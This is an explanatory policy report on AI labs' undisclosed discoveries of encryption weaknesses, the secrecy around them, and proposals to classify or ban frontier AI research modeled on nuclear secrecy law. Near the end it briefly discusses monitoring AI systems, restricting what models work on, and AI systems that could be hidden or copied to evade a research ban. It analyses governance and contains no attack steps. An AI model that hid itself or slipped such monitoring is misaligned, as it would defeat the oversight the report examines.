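### Who knew what, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the weaknesses first and have declined to publish exact dates. They say they reported them to the government "promptly". The NSA probably knew by the middle of November, because it reportedly asked the companies to pause their research some weeks before December 4 and before the rumours began.

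The review group's published assessment covers only the lattice results. There is no evidence that the group received the undisclosed findings, although individual members may have. Academic cryptographers were mostly silent about those findings, perhaps because they knew nothing or because they had promised not to talk.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed on social media that the company, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had learned something about the weaknesses in confidence, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News. He called it "a big deal" but added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet." He also advised people to assume that the weaknesses affect RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods behind most web encryption. The other companies that endorsed the guidance have not said whether anyone briefed them.

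At least one allied government knew enough about the discovery to confirm it. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that it was new and valid and that he saw no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. KIberblick's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026), a German account of the same reporting, adds that he said the problem was in algorithms other than those in the lattice papers.

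It is unclear whether NIST, which writes civilian encryption standards, had the details. If it did not, it knew less about the weaknesses in those standards than a private company did.

### Did the companies choose secrecy?

The companies present the secrecy as their own decision. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and "are not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines", and they did not mention an order. They described "close consultation" with the government on disclosure, while emphasising the need to move "responsibly and quickly". That phrase may mean they wanted to warn the public sooner than officials did, or it may be ordinary public relations.

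The strongest sign of government pressure is a New York Times report, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. As of December 4, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. OpenAI had reportedly already isolated its cryptography work inside the company.

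It is unknown whether either company agreed to a pause. In their joint statement, the companies did not mention the request but defended their research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The companies may have agreed with the government about secrecy, but they also had reasons not to refuse the NSA's request. Six months earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. In the statement, Clayton also reminded the companies of their commitments in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on self-policing that AI companies signed with President Trump in September.

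### Coordinated disclosure without a deadline

The companies' approach resembles coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits, often about 90 days, before publishing so that the maker can fix it. Here the companies told the government, at least one major provider of internet services was briefed, and the public got a general warning.

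The practice fits a mathematical weakness less well because no single maker can repair it with an update. Everyone who uses the affected method has to replace it, which can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, and Cloudflare brought its target forward from 2029 to the end of 2027. Under an order Trump signed in June, federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems, and until 2035 to move the rest.

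The companies have announced no date for publishing the details. If they wait for most users to change encryption methods, the details could stay secret into the 2030s. Disclosure deadlines for software flaws put pressure on slow software makers to fix them, but nothing similar is putting pressure on slow users here.

### Nondisclosure agreements

Soghoian wrote that the people who know are, as he understands it, "sworn to secrecy". He added that if they speak publicly, they risk losing access to information about the most important event in their field during their careers. He did not name a source or describe the terms, and no agreement has become public.

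The penalty Prince described, missing the next briefing, is one for breaking a private promise. Someone who leaked classified information would also have to worry about prison. His statement that he could not give details "yet" also sounds more like an agreement with an end date than like government secrecy, but someone with a security clearance might have said the same thing.

### Classification and formal orders

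The born-secret rule does not cover encryption, and ordinary classification applies only to information with a tie to the government. The companies found the weaknesses while testing their own models, so there seems to be no such tie unless they did the work under a government contract. Reporting a weakness to the NSA does not give the agency ownership of it.

The NSA can still classify its own work, such as its assessment of how useful the weaknesses are and whether it already knew about them. According to KIberblick, the agency has also spent months testing encryption standards with AI and is keeping the results secret.

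Officials might be able to classify the companies' future findings too if the companies accepted the arrangement the NSA reportedly asked for, because a small team that coordinates with the agency might work under a government contract or with government secrets.

Other kinds of order are possible, but none is publicly known. A secrecy order is unlikely because it depends on a patent application. Commerce could have sent an export-control letter like the one in June. Anthropic publicised that letter, so its silence now is some evidence that it has not received another, but a secret order would leave little public trace.

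The government also has a process for deciding whether to tell the public about security flaws that it finds itself. Soghoian thinks this process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. That would matter if the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies did, though there is no public evidence that it did. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in any decision to keep such a weakness secret, because an earlier warning could have prevented a rushed migration.

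### The case for delay

Publishing the methods now would help attackers immediately, while most defenders would need years to respond. It would also expose data that adversaries have already stolen, which no upgrade can protect. Philip Reiner, head of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, said in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that the companies had "disclosed responsibly".

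Even naming the affected algorithms carries some risk, because a hostile government with a capable AI model could focus its search on them. The companies' finding that these weaknesses had always existed also supports caution, because someone else can find them without stealing anything.

Secrecy protects people only if the companies can keep the secret. CBS News pointed out that hackers might steal new code-breaking algorithms from the AI companies, whose recent security record is poor. A stolen method would be especially dangerous if defenders had delayed upgrading because they did not know which systems were weak.

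### The case for publishing sooner

Much of the criticism concerned the lattice papers, for which the argument for delay was weakest. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, saw "little reason to keep it secret for so long" because the result did not endanger anyone's online security, according to *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* in The Straits Times. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received an early copy, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners.

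Two weeks is a short time for experts to check four difficult papers, and an error in such a paper could also have caused alarm. But Anthropic could have announced early that the result did not affect systems in use. Aaronson and Kobeissi both gave that reassurance without revealing anything dangerous.

This criticism is harder to apply to the undisclosed weaknesses, because the details might help someone attack a real system. Soghoian argues that the public has had too little information to act sensibly. He wrote that "panic is an expensive way to do major IT upgrades" and warned that hurried changes can take important systems down.

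Without official details, outsiders have speculated. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the methods in the NSA's guidance and inferred that the problem might affect 256-bit elliptic curves, even without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that someone had broken P-256, one of those curves. He cautioned that cryptographers can call something "broken" if an attack is faster than expected, even if nobody could carry it out. Sources told the Financial Times that RSA with 2,048-bit keys was not broken. No official has confirmed any of these claims.

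Foreign intelligence agencies can read the same clues and have more experts to interpret them, so keeping the names of the algorithms secret may harm ordinary users more than it hinders attackers. An official list would help a small company decide which systems to replace first. If the list left out the methods, a well-funded attacker would learn little from it that Valsorda had not already suggested.

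The review group asked AI companies to report their failed attacks as well as their successful ones, including which systems resisted, what their models tried and how much effort they spent. The companies could publish much of that without describing any working attack, and it would help organisations choose which encryption systems to move to.

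## Should AI research be classified by law as nuclear research was?

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have kept their encryption findings secret without any law forcing them to. Some researchers think Congress could require secrecy for AI research itself, using the Atomic Energy Act as a model. Such a law would probably be unconstitutional unless it covered only a few methods that the government could show to be dangerous. It would also be harder to enforce than the nuclear rule, because someone who knows how to build a bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, while someone who knows a better way to train AI models may need only some computer chips.

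Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, contributed to the three most detailed works on the idea. The institute's researchers argue that people are not ready to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, and that building it too early could cause human extinction. Readers who think that danger is unlikely have less reason to accept the drawbacks of what they propose.

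### A secrecy law for AI research

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) call both licensing AI models and classifying AI research sound policies, but do not say governments should prioritise them. Under the classification policy, Congress would let certain agencies classify some kinds of AI research, including work done outside the government. Anyone who published this research before officials declassified it would face penalties like those for disclosing other classified information.

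They do not say which research should be secret or which agency should decide. They also do not say whether secrecy would begin as soon as the information is created, as with Restricted Data, or only when an official classifies it. If it began at creation, a graduate student could break the law by posting a paper that no official had ever seen.

Mark and Scher rely mostly on the intelligence agencies to catch violators, and they expect the work to be extremely difficult. They cite Jack Teixeira, who was arrested in 2023 after secret military documents circulated in online chat rooms. Teixeira at least had authorised access to secrets and had accepted rules about them, whereas most AI researchers have made no such promise and can do some of their research on a home computer.

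The institute also lists the study as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025). It calls the analysis a starting point because the subject is outside its team's usual expertise.

Secrecy alone would not address the institute's main worry, which is a model that its own developer cannot control. A company could obey the law by keeping a new training method secret and still use the method to build a more powerful model. The law would do more to keep the method from criminals and foreign governments.

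### A ban on the research itself

The second proposal would forbid the work as well as its publication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in 2025. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.

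A limit on computing power would weaken as methods improved. By the estimate they use, the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22, too few to need approval, in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research on:

- training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train;
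- ways to spread training across many sites, or otherwise evade the limits;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

The research division of an international technical body, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into two categories. "Controlled" work could continue under monitoring, while nobody could do, fund, teach or publish "prohibited" work. The division could change the definitions as the technology changed. A council would govern the whole agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China.

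Scher and colleagues cite the born-secret rule as a precedent and compare the research division to the NNSA, though DOE's Director of Classification makes most decisions about Restricted Data. But their draft treaty goes well beyond the Atomic Energy Act, which doesn't forbid anyone to work out Restricted Data. American weapons laboratories produce such data, whereas the treaty would bar all governments from doing the prohibited research, even in secret.

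They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that no government is ready to sign such a treaty. They argue that the restriction is necessary because limits on chips alone would eventually fail.

### How governments would catch violators

Each country would need an agency to stay in touch with researchers whose work is close to the forbidden areas, punish violations and give people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, and no employment contract could stop them from reporting a violation.

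The draft also allows inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in each country. The council would have to approve each one by consensus. With only the United States and China on the council, either could presumably block an inspection of its own territory.

In his 2026 study of enforcement, Scher ranks 28 methods for detecting or preventing violations, but he does not say which research governments should ban. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be best for finding secret projects. He suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the American securities regulator does, which gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also lists sting operations and lie detectors, though he acknowledges that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening.

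Known AI companies would be easier to watch. An AI program could read all their code and flag possible violations without showing trade secrets to a human inspector. Inspectors could also check large training runs for methods that nobody knew before the ban. A secret project might still invent such a method but could not safely use it on the large computers that inspectors monitor.

Small experiments are the biggest gap. Scher cites a study that traced the innovations behind two leading models and found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips and become easier to find.

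Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative. It depends on whether researchers believe governments would enforce the ban. He also warns that officials could use some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### Would the First Amendment allow it?

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic research on AI and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. It probably also protects training algorithms, but not weights. A research secrecy law would therefore apply mainly to protected material.

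A law that restricts papers because of their subject is content-based. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass. A ban on publishing a specific method for defeating a model's safeguards might survive, but a ban on publishing improvements to machine learning would cover far too much harmless work.

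The government's best recent precedent may be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organisations, without requiring proof that either was planning an imminent attack. Mark and Scher cite the case to defend licences for AI models, since it allows the government to act on future risks. But the group in *Holder* wanted to work directly with the terrorist organisations, and the Court noted that its members could still speak independently. A secrecy law for AI would stop researchers from discussing restricted work with anyone.

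The government would face an even harder test if it sought a prior restraint, a court order blocking publication in advance. Under the Pentagon Papers standard, it would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, and classification alone would not prove that. Mark and Scher consider this the largest obstacle to classifying AI research. They advise lawmakers to avoid blanket bans and base the law on dangers that could meet the test.

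The government met the standard for prior restraint, at least provisionally, in the *Progressive* case, but the judge there knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The encryption weaknesses that companies reported in 2026 are better evidence of danger, but they are specific findings. Suppressing a paper on cheaper training would be much harder to justify, because someone would have to build a model with the method and then misuse it before any harm occurred.

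The government could prosecute authors after publication instead. Mark and Scher note that it rarely does so in leak cases, partly because a trial can expose more secrets. Prosecutors also tend to choose the Espionage Act even when nuclear secrets are involved, as they did with Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing documents to Israel. An AI secrecy law might therefore work mostly through fear, which would affect careful researchers more than reckless ones.

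### Congress would have to act

No agency now has the power to classify private AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. A court would almost certainly treat control over AI research as such a question, since private investors put more than $100 billion into AI in 2024. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also stopped judges from deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

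Mark and Scher doubt that a President could use the Defense Production Act to stop the publication of AI research. The statute is meant to secure supplies for national defence, and stopping a paper's publication does not provide any. President Biden used the Act in his 2023 order on AI, but nobody challenged that order in court before President Trump revoked it.

Even with authority from Congress, an agency might act too slowly. A major rule can need up to 90 days of White House review, then 30 to 60 days or more of public comment, then another 90 days of review. Collecting information from ten or more companies requires a separate approval, which takes 208 days by Mark and Scher's count, or 268 with the budget office's final review. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these steps. But the exemptions would also remove researchers' main opportunity to tell officials that a definition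 was too broad.

Writing the definition is the harder task. In 1954 Congress described Restricted Data in three short clauses that have needed little change since. An equally fixed definition for AI would soon be out of date. If Congress let officials keep revising the definition, as the draft treaty does, researchers would have trouble knowing from one month to the next whether their work was a crime, and a judge might find the law too vague to enforce.

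### What a researcher could expect from the process

The Constitution also requires fair procedures when the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce mistakes, and how much a better procedure would burden the government. In an emergency, officials can act first and hold a hearing later, as when they seize diseased food.

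Mark and Scher suggest that a system for AI research could copy the procedures of the Atomic Energy Act. Those procedures would be a poor model because they give a private author without a clearance neither a hearing nor a deadline for an answer. These gaps have harmed few people so far, but researchers publish thousands of AI papers every year, so even a small error rate would affect many of them.

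The rules would also fall short of what courts expect from a licensing system for speech. Mark and Scher list four safeguards: clear standards, quick decisions, review by a judge, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. DOE keeps its detailed standards secret. A system for AI would probably need published criteria, a deadline of days or weeks, and judges with security clearance to read the disputed paper.

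### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI research has no boundary like the one that confines Restricted Data to nuclear subjects, because the same training methods produce models for translation, medicine and hacking. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in a paper mainly about machine translation. According to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, the transformer cut the computing needed for a given ability about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Had the draft treaty been in force in 2017, an official could easily have approved the paper as research on a particular use.

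The government also controlled the nuclear field in a way it has never controlled AI. The 1946 Act made it the owner of the country's fissionable material, and most of the scientists who knew the secrets worked for it or its contractors. Secrecy law therefore mostly restricted what they could say about government work. Private companies pay for most AI research, and a secrecy law could destroy the value of what they have built. Mark and Scher note that the government might have to compensate the companies, but leave that question to others.

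Big companies might welcome such a law, since they already keep many of their methods secret from competitors. University researchers and open-source developers would lose much more, because they depend on publishing.

Scarce material probably did more than secrecy to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and only a handful of companies make them, so governments could plausibly track new ones. But anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them at almost no cost and run them on far fewer chips than training required. A rival could therefore use stolen weights without the manufacturing that a stolen weapon design would still require.

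The small number of leading experts is a better argument for the proposals. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people may be critical to frontier development. Officials could interview that many. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic training in the field. The physicists who agreed to withhold their uranium papers in 1940 were a much smaller community, and most of them feared the same enemy.

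AI systems may weaken the comparison further by rediscovering secrets on their own. The government can order a scientist not to publish an idea, but other scientists may discover it independently, as German engineers did with the gas centrifuge. A capable model could greatly speed up that process. Scher expects that AI systems may do much or all of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect, in which case a violator would need chips but no human experts. AI systems are also easy to copy and easier to hide than a team of people.

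Scher also thinks governments would have one advantage, because spying on an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than spying on a person. Companies could filter what their models work on, or governments could let monitored chips run only approved models. Neither measure would stop someone from running a capable open-weight model on a few unmonitored chips. He therefore considers preventing the development of models that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. That would keep people from building some of the most useful software tools, and it goes far beyond anything in the Atomic Energy Act.

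### What nuclear secrecy achieved and what it cost

Defenders of nuclear secrecy have one excellent example, the American result on graphite that physicists kept from Germany during the war. Enrico Fermi later credited his fellow physicist Leo Szilard, not generals or security officers, with starting the practice of withholding results. The example supports holding back a specific result for a few years among people who agree on the danger, but it gives much less support to a permanent law that binds everyone.

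Mark and Scher also note that nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, that nine countries have them and that no terrorist group is known to have any. They sensibly say only that secrecy "may" have contributed indirectly to this record. Deterrence, treaties and control of nuclear material explain it at least as well. Legal secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the wartime project, from testing its first bomb in 1949.

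The harm to researchers is easier to document. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues wrote up their discovery of plutonium early in 1941, but the paper did not appear until 1946. The delay did Seaborg little lasting harm, since he shared a Nobel Prize in 1951. He had more reason to complain later, when DOE reviewers deleted passages from the journal he had kept as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. According to his 1994 *Science* article, "Secrecy Runs Amok", the deletions included a passage about taking his children trick-or-treating.

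The 1946 Act also denied American nuclear information to British scientists who had helped build the first bombs. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, so the Act led the two allies to duplicate a good deal of work without preventing another nuclear power.

James Newman and Byron Miller, lawyers who had helped draft the 1946 Act, criticized its secrecy rules two years later, comparing them to a tribe's efforts to guard a sacred idol from thieves. Mark and Scher reprint the passage in a footnote but don't answer it.

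Secrecy could also hinder work on AI safety, a harm it did not cause with nuclear weapons. Outside researchers often find the flaws in AI models, and some safety work also makes models more capable. Training models on human ratings, for example, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. A law against publishing methods that increase ability could easily have kept this one from safety researchers.

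### Marc Andreessen's account

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, claims that Biden administration officials raised the possibility of classifying AI research in meetings with him in Washington in May 2024. He said on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast that December that he had told them they could not lock down AI because universities everywhere taught the mathematics behind it. By his account, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War, taking them out of the research community, and could do the same to the mathematics of AI if it had to.

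Andreessen was describing conversations he took part in, so his account is better evidence than a rumour. But he had reasons to make them sound alarming, because his firm stood to lose from tighter rules and he said the meetings had helped persuade him to support Trump. No transcript of the meetings appears to be public.

The historical claim he attributes to the officials is partly true. The government kept its research on controlled fusion secret for most of the 1950s and released it in 1958, and it still restricts subjects close to weapons design. But physics as a whole stayed open. The closest precedent for restricting a branch of mathematics, Admiral Inman's proposal on cryptography, never became law.

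There is little public evidence of a plan to treat AI this way. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, a Commerce Department agency recommended against restricting open-weight models for the time being. Biden's national security memorandum that October ordered classified tests of AI models but did not order private AI research to be kept secret. An official may still have made the remark, perhaps as a warning or a loose comparison, but only Congress could have authorised such a policy.
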